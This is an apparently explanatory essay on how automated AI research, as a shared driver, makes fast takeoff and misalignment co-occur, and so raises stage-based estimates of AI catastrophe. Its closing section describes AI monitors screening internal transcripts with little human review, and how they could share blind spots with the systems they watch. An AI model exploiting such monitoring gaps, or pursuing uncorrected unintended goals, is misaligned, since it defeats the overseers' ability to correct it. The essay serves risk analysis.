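# How automated AI research as a shared cause changes joint probability estimates of AI catastrophe

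## Stage-based estimates and the assumption of independence

Many forecasters estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, in stages. They split the catastrophe into premises that must all hold, give each premise a probability, and multiply the probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives 35% to the premise that AI passes very quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it, and 35% to the premise that powerful AI systems pursue goals nobody meant them to have. If the two premises are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.35 × 0.35, or 12.25%. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 0 to 35%.

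If two premises each have a probability of 35%, the probability that both hold can be anywhere from 0, if they exclude each other, to 35%, if neither ever holds without the other. It can't be higher because both premises can't hold more often than either one does. The minimum is zero only because the individual probabilities are low. Two premises at 70% must both hold in at least 40% of cases, since 70 and 70 exceed 100 by 40. Assuming independence gives about 12% for the two premises at 35%, but that is only one point in the range, and a forecaster can't justify choosing it from the two 35% estimates alone.

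### Terms

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI, and a fast takeoff takes months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a period in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. This definition does not specify a starting or end level of AI, so an intelligence explosion could stop short of vastly superhuman AI.

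Misalignment here means that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, and that nobody has corrected this by the time the systems are powerful enough for it to be dangerous. Alignment verification means checking whether a system has the intended goals and whether the safety research about it is correct. Automated AI research means AI systems designing, running and interpreting AI research with little human labour.

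The separate probability of a premise, which textbooks call the marginal probability, is its probability averaged over all cases, whether or not the other premises hold. The conditional probability is its probability given that specified other premises hold, and the joint probability is the probability that all the premises hold together. A separate probability is harder to report than it seems. Someone who answers "35%" to a question about misalignment has given one only if they weighted futures with and without a fast takeoff by how likely each is, rather than imagining a single vivid scenario.

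### The chain rule

For two premises A and B, the joint probability is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

By the chain rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), whether or not A and B are independent. This follows from the definition of P(B given A) as P(A and B) divided by P(A), which requires P(A) to be greater than zero.

With the invented figures, 3,500 of 10,000 equally likely futures contain a fast takeoff. If misalignment occurs in half of those, 1,750 futures contain both, and the joint probability is 17.5%. The overall probability of misalignment can still be 35%, because another 1,750 misaligned futures can lie among the 6,500 without a fast takeoff, where they make up about 27%. A forecaster who reports only the two 35% figures leaves out the difference between a 50% chance of misalignment with a fast takeoff and a 27% chance without one.

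The table repeats the count for other conditional probabilities, with both separate probabilities fixed at 35%, so their product is 12.25% in every row. The last column gives the correction factor, which is the joint probability divided by that product.

| Misalignment given a fast takeoff | Misalignment given no fast takeoff | Joint probability | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.8% | 0% | 0 |
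| 20% | 43.1% | 7% | 0.57 |
| 35% | 35% | 12.25% | 1 |
| 50% | 26.9% | 17.5% | 1.43 |
| 100% | 0% | 35% | 2.86 |

The shortcut P(A) × P(B) gives the right answer only in the middle row, where A and B are independent, so learning that A holds does not change the probability of B.

The rule extends to any number of premises by treating those already counted as one event, so that P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). Tsun illustrates this with a shuffled deck of 52 cards in the university textbook *Probability & Statistics with Applications to Computing*. The probability that the top three cards are the ace of spades, the ten of clubs and the four of diamonds, in that order, is 1/52 × 1/51 × 1/50, or 1 in 132,600. Each card on its own has a 1 in 52 chance of being in its position, and multiplying those three probabilities gives 1 in 140,608. The correction factor is only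 about 1.06 because removing one card changes the rest of the deck so little.

Tsun also points out that the premises can come in any order. A forecaster can start with the probability of misalignment and then estimate the probability of a fast takeoff given misalignment. If the estimates are coherent, the joint probability is the same in either order, which makes reordering a useful check. But a conditional probability carries no information about causes. P(B given A) can exceed P(B) because A helps cause B, because B helps cause A, or because a third factor makes both more probable.

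Independence becomes a stronger assumption as the number of premises grows. Three premises are independent only if the probability that all three hold equals the product of their separate probabilities, and the same rule holds for each of the three pairs, which makes four equations. Six premises require 57. A forecaster who assumes independence in order to multiply six separate probabilities is therefore making more claims than most people would be willing to assert individually.

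Multiplying stage probabilities is still valid. If the product is too low, the wrong numbers went into it. The best-known complaint about stage-based estimates makes the same point, although its name, the multiple-stage fallacy, suggests that the stages are at fault. The complaint comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, whose example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies out to about 1.6%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Getting through four stages is evidence about a candidate's chances in the fifth. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's first objection, which is that one has to multiply conditional probabilities, judging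 each late stage as it would look in a world where every earlier stage had gone through.

The case works better as an illustration than as proof, because Yudkowsky was guessing at how Silver had reached his numbers. A figure of 50% could be either a conditional or an unconditional probability, and Silver may have meant his late stages as conditional probabilities but set them too low. Readers can't tell which from the figures alone. The same is true of any published list of premises and percentages, unless readers know what question the forecaster was answering with each number. If the forecaster asked "how probable is misalignment, given that takeoff was fast?", the product already accounts for the dependence, and applying a correction factor would count it twice.

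### Conjunctive and disjunctive models

An estimate that multiplies the probabilities of its premises uses a conjunctive risk model. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* defines this as a model in which disaster requires several conditions to occur together, so it is at most as probable as the least probable condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so disaster is at least as probable as the most probable condition. The entry gives philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise model of existential risk from power-seeking AI as a conjunctive example and AI-safety researcher Nate Soares's account as a disjunctive one. Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* also takes the disjunctive approach, describing different ways an AI could become dangerously capable and different ways it could gain autonomy.

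Believing that two conditions share a common cause, and so tend to occur together, is a reason to raise a conjunctive estimate, which requires both conditions, and to lower a disjunctive one, which requires only one of them. The probability that at least one condition holds is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), so if the separate probabilities are fixed, raising the joint probability lowers it. Suppose A and B are two routes to disaster, each with a probability of 35% and each sufficient. The probability of disaster is 57.75% if the routes are independent, 35% if they always occur together, and 70% if they never do.

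Calling AI risk conjunctive or disjunctive settles less than the debate over the labels suggests. *AI Doom Is Not Only Disjunctive* objects that any event can be written as any number of conjunctions or disjunctions, which is logically correct. For example, "disaster needs both premises" and "survival needs only one premise to fail" are the same claim. *A Model-Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes the disagreement in terms of survival, which pessimists think requires several things to all go right and optimists think requires only one of several.

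The EA Forum entry notes that real risks can also mix the two forms. For example, disaster might follow if A and B both hold, or if a third condition, C, holds alone. A stage-based estimate that multiplies the probabilities of A and B covers only the first route, and correcting the product for dependence between them does not account for the probability of disaster through C alone.

### Three meanings of correlation

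People who say that the premises of an AI estimate "are correlated" can mean that the premises tend to be true together, that one person's uncertainties about them move together, or that different people's answers about them move together. These are easy to confuse because in each case one number rises with another.

Nuclear safety has a well-developed vocabulary for correlation between events in the world. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more structures, systems or components from a single shared cause, typically a common manufacturer, environment or maintenance regime. For example, two backup pumps might stop in the same week because the same crew serviced both badly. A plant that relies on the second pump when the first fails therefore has less protection than the product of the two failure rates implies.

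An analyst's uncertainty about several pumps can be correlated even when the pumps share no physical fault. Reactor parts fail so seldom that there is little data on any one of them. Song and Kim explain in *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation* that analysts therefore pool the data from similar components and assume that all of them are equally reliable. If the pooled figure is too optimistic, it is too optimistic for every component. Engineers call this state-of-knowledge correlation, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) notes that one NRC guide calls it epistemic correlation.

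A coin example in Tsun's textbook shows how much difference assuming independence can make. One coin lands heads 30% of the time and another 90%, and somebody picks one at random and flips it three times. An onlooker who doesn't know which coin it is should expect heads on any single flip with probability 60%. Cubing that gives 21.6% for three heads, but the correct figure is 37.8%. The flips don't influence each other, but each head is evidence that the coin is the 90% one, so after a single head the onlooker should put the probability of heads on the next flip at 75%. Similarly, a forecaster who is unsure how far to trust the general arguments about AI risk will probably trust them more about misalignment after learning that they were right about takeoff.

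Both kinds of dependence belong in a forecaster's P(B given A). Nobody can repeat the arrival of advanced AI and count the outcomes, so the probabilities are degrees of belief, and a belief about B can respond to A through a mechanism in the world or through what A reveals. Information can remove only the second kind of dependence. The coin flips become independent once the onlooker knows which coin it is, but knowing all about the negligent crew doesn't repair the second pump.

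Correlation across respondents is different, because it is a pattern in a set of answers and may not describe what any respondent believes. For example, one hypothetical respondent might give 10% to both a fast takeoff and misalignment, and another might give 60% to both, while each regards the premises as independent. Their answers are perfectly correlated, yet each person's correction factor is 1. They give each premise an average of 35%, and the product of those averages is 12.25%, but their own joint probabilities are 1% and 36%, which average 18.5%. A survey analyst therefore gets a different figure depending on whether they multiply or average first. The opposite is also possible. A hundred respondents might all give 35% to each premise and 50% to misalignment conditional on a fast takeoff. Their answers wouldn't vary, so there would be no correlation across them to measure, but each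 respondent's correction factor would be 1.43.

Automated AI research may be a shared driver, a condition that creates correlation in the world by changing the probability of two or more premises. Chan and colleagues argue that it could accelerate AI progress and weaken human oversight of the systems it produces, which would make a fast takeoff and misalignment more likely in the same futures.

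## How one shared cause raises a joint probability

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, and Chan and colleagues think automated AI research could both speed up progress and weaken oversight. If it does, a forecaster who can say how much it changes the probability of each premise can calculate the probability that both are true, instead of guessing at a conditional probability.

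### The formula

Let D be the shared cause, automated AI research strong enough to speed up AI progress substantially, and let d be its probability. Let a₁ be the probability of a fast takeoff if D happens and a₀ the probability if it doesn't, and let b₁ and b₀ be the corresponding probabilities of misalignment.

Suppose, for illustration, that d is 50%. If D happens, the probability of a fast takeoff is 60% and the probability of misalignment is 50%. If D doesn't happen, they are 10% and 20%. Suppose also that the two premises are independent once the forecaster knows whether D has happened. This means that among futures with D, misalignment is equally common whether takeoff is fast or slow, and the same is true among futures without D. The counts in 10,000 equally likely futures are then as follows.

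| | With D | Without D | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Fast takeoff | 3,000 | 500 | 3,500 |
| Misalignment | 2,500 | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| Both | 1,500 | 100 | 1,600 |

Each premise has a probability of 35% on its own, so multiplying the two probabilities gives 12.25%. But both premises hold in 1,600 of the 10,000 futures, or 16%. The correction factor is 0.16 / 0.1225, or about 1.31.

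In symbols, the joint probability is

P(A and B) = d·a₁·b₁ + (1 − d)·a₀·b₀,

where d·a₁·b₁ covers the futures with D and (1 − d)·a₀·b₀ covers the futures without it. The separate probabilities are averages over the same two groups:

P(A) = d·a₁ + (1 − d)·a₀ and P(B) = d·b₁ + (1 − d)·b₀.

Multiplying them gives

P(A)·P(B) = d²·a₁b₁ + (1 − d)²·a₀b₀ + d(1 − d)·(a₁b₀ + a₀b₁).

To find the excess, subtract this from the joint probability. The coefficient on a₁b₁ becomes d − d², which is d(1 − d), and the coefficient on a₀b₀ becomes (1 − d) − (1 − d)², which is also d(1 − d). Everything therefore shares that factor, and the rest factorises:

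P(A and B) − P(A)·P(B) = d(1 − d)·(a₁ − a₀)·(b₁ − b₀).

With the invented numbers, the excess is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0375, which is the difference between 16% and 12.25%.

The simple product is wrong because it includes terms such as a₁b₀, which multiplies the probability of takeoff with automated research by the probability of misalignment without it. No future can both have and lack automated research. In the illustration, the four possible pairings give joint probabilities of 30%, 12%, 5% and 2%, and the simple product is their average, 12.25%. Only the 30% and 2% pairings describe possible futures, and their average is 16%.

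### What each factor does

The factor d(1 − d) measures how uncertain the forecaster is about D. It peaks at 0.25 when d is 0.5 and falls to zero when d is 0 or 1. Someone certain that automated research is coming should multiply the probabilities of the two premises, 0.6 × 0.5, to get a joint probability of 30%, with no correction. The excess is zero because D is the same in every future this forecaster considers, so D can't make some of those futures more dangerous than others, but the risk can still be high in all of them.

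The factor a₁ − a₀ is the effect of D on the probability of a fast takeoff, here 50 percentage points, and b₁ − b₀ is its effect on the probability of misalignment, here 30 points. Both effects must be non-zero for D to create any dependence. If D affected takeoff but left the probability of misalignment at 35%, learning that D had happened would give no information about misalignment, and the joint probability would again be 12.25%. If the effects have opposite signs, the excess is negative, and multiplying the two separate probabilities overestimates the joint probability.

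The philosopher Hans Reichenbach used a travelling theatre troupe to illustrate the same structure. The leading man and the leading lady usually eat together, so bad food tends to make both ill. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), the food is tainted with a probability of 10%, and each actor falls seriously ill with a probability of 80% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Each actor is therefore ill 17% of the time. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill 2.89% of the time, but the shared food raises this to 7.3%, a correction factor of about 2.5. The excess formula gives the same gap: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0441.

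According to Reichenbach's principle, if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they must have a common cause that accounts for the correlation. Philosophers have disputed this, partly because of quantum mechanics, but the forecaster needs only the reverse inference, from common cause to correlation, which follows algebraically. If D raises the probability of each premise, and the premises are independent of each other both with D and without it, then they are positively correlated overall.

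### Updating on the driver

The formula gives the same answer as an ordinary update on evidence. Suppose a forecaster learns only that takeoff was fast. Of the 3,500 futures with a fast takeoff, 3,000 contain D, so the probability of D rises from 50% to about 86%. The forecaster then averages the two misalignment figures with the new weights:

0.857 × 0.5 + 0.143 × 0.2 ≈ 0.457.

The probability of misalignment has risen from 35% to about 46%, and multiplying 0.35 by 0.457 gives the joint probability of 16%. If takeoff is not fast, the probability of D falls to about 31% and the probability of misalignment to about 29%.

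In this calculation, a fast takeoff changes the estimate for misalignment only because it is evidence about D, not because it causes misalignment. A forecaster who already knew that AI research had been automated would stay at 50% for misalignment after learning of the takeoff. Reichenbach called this "screening off", meaning that once we know whether D is true, learning that one premise is true doesn't change the probability of the other.

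Conversely, learning of misalignment raises the probability of a fast takeoff. D changes the probability of misalignment less than it changes the probability of a fast takeoff, so misalignment is weaker evidence of D and raises the probability of D only to about 71%. But a fast takeoff depends strongly on D, so its probability still rises to 46%.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes a similar update. When an inspection finds a deficiency that could have affected every redundant component in a system, the agency raises its estimate of the probability of a common-cause failure. It has found that this increase often contributes substantially to the deficiency's risk significance.

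### Adding more premises

A fast takeoff and misaligned systems don't amount to a catastrophe if people notice the problem and contain it. So suppose the estimate has a third premise, a failed human response, with a probability of 60% with D and 30% without it. Its separate probability is 45%. The product of the three separate probabilities is 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.45, or about 5.5%. The joint probability is

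0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.09 + 0.003 = 9.3%.

The correction factor has risen from 1.31 to 1.69.

The chain rule shows why. The forecaster estimates the human response on the condition that the first two premises hold, and together they raise the probability of D to about 94%. The probability of a failed response is then about 58% instead of 45%, and the joint probability is 0.35 × 0.457 × 0.581, which is again 9.3%. Someone who multiplies separate probabilities uses a 50% chance of D at every stage and so ignores the evidence from earlier stages.

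The next table adds premises that, like the human response, each have a probability of 60% with D and 30% without it.

| Number of premises | Product of separate probabilities | Joint probability | Correction factor | D, if all the premises hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.25% | 16% | 1.31 | 94% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 9.3% | 1.69 | 97% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 2.21 | 98% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 3.3% | 2.93 | 99% |
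| 6 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 3.89 | 99.6% |

Once D is nearly certain, every further premise has a probability close to 60%, while the forecaster using separate probabilities assigns it 45%. Each further premise therefore increases the factor by about a third. The gap in percentage points falls from 3.8 with three premises to 1.5 with six, because the joint probability is shrinking. Compounding matters most to someone who wants to know whether a risk is nearer to one in 200 or one in 50.

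*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) breaks a fast catastrophe into six conditions. They cover whether a superintelligent agent arrives, what it knows at the start, how quickly it learns the rest, how quickly it turns knowledge into control, whether knowledge and control suffice for catastrophe, and whether the agent misuses that capacity. Luuk aims to show which conditions might fail, especially where an agent would need slow physical experiments.

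But two of these conditions also share a driver other than automated research, which is whether the decisive actions are purely digital. If they are, Luuk argues, the agent can both learn and gain control quickly. In Luuk's simulations, which bear only on learning, an agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time to finish in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one. The physical tests took 100 times as long, and greater intelligence could not shorten them. Anyone who put a separate probability on each of these conditions would have to check whether they had averaged over the same uncertainty about digital and physical routes in both estimates.

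Adding a premise that is equally probable with and without D doesn't change the correction factor, because it multiplies the joint probability and the product by the same number.

Safety measures are a more extreme case, because there can be many of them and disaster requires all to fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the techniques always fail together.

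Most realistic cases lie between independence and perfect correlation, and a shared cause can put them close to perfect correlation. Dung and Mai consider extreme or abrupt growth in AI capabilities a potential failure mode for most of the seven alignment techniques they review. Suppose, for illustration, that such growth has a 5% probability and gives each of ten techniques a 90% chance of failing. If each technique's overall failure rate is 10%, it fails about 5.8% of the time without such growth. The probability that all ten fail together is then about 1.7%, more than 170 million times the figure under independence. Nearly all of that 1.7% comes from cases where the growth occurs.

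### Why a small correlation coefficient can hide a large correction

People often describe dependence with a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for independent events. The formula for two yes-or-no events appears in Frye (2008), in *Correlation and Asset Correlation in the Structural Portfolio Model*, a paper about how often firms default on their debts together:

correlation = (P(A and B) − P(A)·P(B)) / √(P(A)·(1 − P(A))·P(B)·(1 − P(B))).

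The correlation between a fast takeoff and misalignment is 0.0375 / 0.2275, or about 0.16. Most people who work with statistics would call that weak. One premise accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the other, yet the joint probability is 31% higher than the product of the two separate probabilities.

The coefficient and the correction both divide the same excess of 3.75 points, but by different amounts. The coefficient divides it by the largest possible excess, which is 22.75 points because the joint probability can't exceed 35% and the product is 12.25%. The result means that D has moved the premises about a sixth of the way from independence to perfect overlap. The correction divides the excess by the product, 12.25%, which is much smaller than 22.75 points, so the correction is larger than the coefficient.

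For a given positive correlation, the ratio of the joint probability to the product of the separate probabilities is larger when the premises are less probable. If both premises have probability p and their correlation is r, this ratio, the correction factor, is 1 + r(1 − p)/p. With the illustration's value of r, it is about 2.5 when both premises have a probability of 10% and 1.02 when both have a probability of 90%. Even if two premises are only weakly correlated, a forecaster therefore needs to know how probable they are to tell whether the correction matters.

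Frye recognises that the correlation between defaults may be more familiar, but emphasises the joint default rate because it follows more directly from the model. The joint rate is also easier to use. Together with the two separate probabilities, it determines the probability of every outcome. In the running example, both premises hold in 16% of futures, exactly one holds in 38%, and neither holds in 46%. Under independence the figures would be 12.25%, 45.5% and 42.25%. So a shared cause also makes it more likely that neither problem arises, and less likely that exactly one does.

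### Independence given the driver

All of this assumed that fast takeoff and misalignment are independent once D is settled. A forecaster can check this by estimating the probability of misalignment given that AI research has been automated, then estimating it again given that takeoff was also fast. If the two estimates differ, D doesn't explain all of the dependence. I expect they would differ for most people who take these arguments seriously, because speed could be dangerous in itself.

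Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this. The paper is about agreements to pause advanced AI, and its takeoff period starts when AI has automated machine-learning engineering, so something like D holds throughout. Speed still varies, because it depends on how much computing power a developer puts into research. The monthly risk of a catastrophic failure or loss of control is

(h(F) + k(F) × speed) × e^(−S),

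where F is the level of capability, speed is the rate at which F rises, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the danger of having a system of that capability in use at all. The term with k(F) is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. At a given capability and a given stock of knowledge, faster progress means a higher monthly risk.

A faster takeoff is not necessarily riskier overall. Doubling the speed doubles the monthly danger from training new systems but halves the number of months, so with S fixed the total doesn't change. Speed also affects S, however, because safety knowledge builds up with calendar time in Gan's baseline. A faster developer therefore reaches each level of capability with less safety knowledge. On Gan's figures, finishing in 9 months instead of 18 would make the training danger of the last steps about 2.2 times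 as high. The danger from systems in use would barely change at that point, because the higher monthly risk would last half as long.

Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The learning rate, for instance, comes from assuming that a safety regime would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The model also concerns catastrophe, which comes later than misalignment. Still, it describes a plausible way for speed to matter after research is automated.

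The running illustration can include such an effect. Suppose a fast takeoff adds ten percentage points to the probability of misalignment, with or without D. To keep the averages at 50% and 20%, misalignment must have a probability of 54% with D and a fast takeoff, 44% with D and a slower one, and 29% and 19% in the corresponding cases without D. The joint probability becomes

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.29 = 17.65%,

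and the correction factor rises from 1.31 to 1.44. The excess over the product is now 5.4 points. D accounts for 3.75 of them, as before, and the direct effect of speed accounts for the other 1.65. In general, the total excess is the driver's part plus the average dependence left over within each state of D. That leftover can be negative too, in which case the shared-cause formula overshoots.

Treating D as a yes-or-no event also leaves out some dependence. Automated research comes in degrees, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that when a common cause can take many values, sorting them into two groups generally won't make its effects independent. Suppose half of the futures with D have moderate automation, with a 40% chance of a fast takeoff and a 40% chance of misalignment. The other half have extreme automation, and the chances are 80% and 60%. The averages are still 60%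 and 50%, but the joint probability rises to 17% because both chances are higher in the extreme futures.

Defining D too broadly causes a related problem. If "automated AI research" meant "whatever makes AI progress extremely fast", D would be little more than another name for a fast takeoff. The formula would still give a valid joint probability, but D would no longer explain why takeoff was fast. In the illustration, D and a fast takeoff are distinct because 40% of the futures with D have no fast takeoff and 10% of the futures without D have one.

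### Uncertainty about the general picture

The derivation does not require D to be a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* points out that something can meet all of Reichenbach's conditions without being a common cause. D could instead be a claim about how AI works, such as "the general arguments for AI risk are broadly right". A forecaster might give that claim a probability of 50%, and put the two premises at 60% and 50% if it were true and at 10% and 20% if it were false. The joint probability would then be 16%, the same as before.

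This matters when forecasters handle uncertainty by giving each premise a range and sampling from it. If they sample each premise separately, they will often pair a high figure for takeoff with a low figure for misalignment, even if the same picture of AI would have made both high. With the invented numbers, separate draws give 2%, 5%, 12% or 30% and average 12.25%, while a single draw that sets both gives only 2% or 30% and averages 16%. Joseph Carlsmith acknowledges the general difficulty in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Low and high estimates for his premises gave a range of roughly 1% to 40%, and sampling narrowed it a bit but didn't capture some kinds of correlation.

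A forecaster can be uncertain about both automated research and the general picture, W. Suppose W has a 50% probability, independent of D, and raises the probability of a fast takeoff by 10 percentage points and of misalignment by 30, with or without D. These effects are centred so that both separate probabilities stay at 35%. D and W then define four kinds of future, each with a probability of 25%, and the premises are independent within each kind.

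| | Fast takeoff | Misalignment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and W | 65% | 65% | 42.25% |
| D without W | 55% | 35% | 19.25% |
| W without D | 15% | 35% | 5.25% |
| Neither | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |

The average of the last column is 16.75%, which makes the correction factor about 1.37. W contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.75 percentage points, and D contributes 3.75. These contributions can be added only because D and W are independent and neither changes the size of the other's effect. If automated research were much more dangerous in futures where the general arguments are right, the forecaster would have to fill in the four rows directly and average them.

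## How automated research could both speed up AI progress and weaken alignment checks

In the running illustration, automated AI research adds 50 percentage points to the probability of a fast takeoff and 30 to the probability of misalignment. The argument for both increases is that as AI systems take over research work, a company could do more research, which would speed up AI progress, while people could check a smaller share of it, which would make misalignment easier to miss.

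### The research feedback loop

A company with enough computing power can run AI systems as researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's current computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The AI researchers would look for better algorithms, data and code. A better algorithm reaches the same capability with less computing power, so the same chips can support more or better AI researchers, who find further improvements. A company can use an improved model for research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

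This loop doesn't guarantee acceleration, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems do all the research, that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, twice as many researchers finish the second in 9 months and the third takes less than 7, so progress accelerates. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

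Economists summarise this balance as the returns to research effort, r. When progress is steady, r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Once AI systems do all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at the same rate if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1. In the illustration, r is about 1.7 in the accelerating case and 0.6 in the slowing one.

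Chan and colleagues cite historical estimates of r by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates rest on limited data and simplified models. The estimates are evidence about a₁, the probability of a fast takeoff if automated research arrives, but not about d, the probability that it arrives.

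AI systems don't yet do all the research, so the current question is whether partial automation is enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which better AI keeps speeding up progress even if human labour and compute stay fixed. It can be written as

r × u × c > 1,

where u is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%, and c is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. The product traces one improvement around the loop. A 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by c%, which raises research effort by u × c%, which eventually raises efficiency by r × u × c%. If that is more than the original 1%, each round is bigger than the one before.

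Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They set c to 6.5, using the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. With these values, the acceleration is self-sustaining if a one-point gain on the index raises research effort by about 15%. One point is the gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

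The actual productivity gain seems to have been smaller than a self-sustaining acceleration would have required. Early in 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Models then gained about 16 index points, and Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out at about 9% per point. A self-sustaining acceleration would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. But they also think the gain per point has been growing, in which case the latest point added more to productivity than the average point did.

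The conclusion depends heavily on r. If r is 1.2, the threshold falls from 15% to about 13%. If r is 1.9, the threshold is about 8%, and the 9% estimate exceeds it. Combining numbers from different studies is rough, but it shows that the published estimates of r vary too much to establish whether current gains exceed the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also place current gains below the threshold but approaching it, though they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't a separate finding.

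In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), higher research productivity can also speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. D, the shared driver, requires only a substantial speed-up, so D could be true even if a company fell short of the self-amplification threshold. Falling short would be evidence against a takeoff in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. Even then, a test at one company could mislead, because in the same model shared improvements can make the whole industry self-amplifying when no single company is.

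### Compute and other bottlenecks

The most serious objection to the speed chain is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. Ten times as many automated researchers sharing the same chips might mostly produce a longer queue of untested ideas. The AI researcher Noam Brown has suggested that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the compute would probably make less progress than companies make today. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Automated researchers also need compute to run. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

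Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far extra labour can replace compute from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of the two. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Much depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, Chan and colleagues say, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. If small experiments are a good guide to what works at large scale, the compute bottleneck mostly disappears. Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, but nobody knows how far they can extrapolate.

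Some algorithmic improvements may pay off only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at the frontier than at small scale. They also work through an extreme case in which training compute limits how much a better algorithm can help. In that case, if compute stopped growing, capabilities would eventually stall no matter how good the algorithms became.

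AI could also speed up only some parts of research. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced that process's compute use to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven improvement to produce bursts of growth that fade once the unimproved part limits progress.

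They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code against a clear measure of success, from the broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy. AI systems could become extraordinarily good at improving algorithms but progress much more slowly at work where success is hard to measure. Algorithmic progress would then accelerate without producing vastly superhuman AI, so it would not be a fast takeoff in the sense used here.

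Training time also limits how fast AI can progress. The longest training runs take three months or more, so a developer that needs a new run for every generation can produce only a few generations a year. Developers can partly avoid this delay by training an existing model further, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much this helps.

These bottlenecks reduce a₁, and so narrow the gap between a₁ and a₀, the probability of a fast takeoff without automated research. They are much weaker evidence that a₁ is below a₀. A shortage of compute could make a million extra researchers nearly useless, but it's hard to see how adding them would slow progress.

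### How automation weakens checks

Misalignment, as defined here, includes failing to correct wrong goals in time, so weaker alignment verification makes misalignment more likely even if training produces wrong goals no more often than before. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how companies hand over to AI systems first the research, then its review, and finally the decisions about what to do next.

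Companies have already handed most of the review to AI. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read at most about one transcript in a million. OpenAI's reporting implies that people reviewed between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding sessions.

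A low share could be enough if the filter picks the right 50 transcripts for people to read, but the reviewers then depend on the filter. An AI monitor may have the same blind spots as the system it monitors, especially if the two are closely related, and people who read only what it flags would be unlikely to discover them. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the later steps, in which AI systems summarise the flagged material and people review it.

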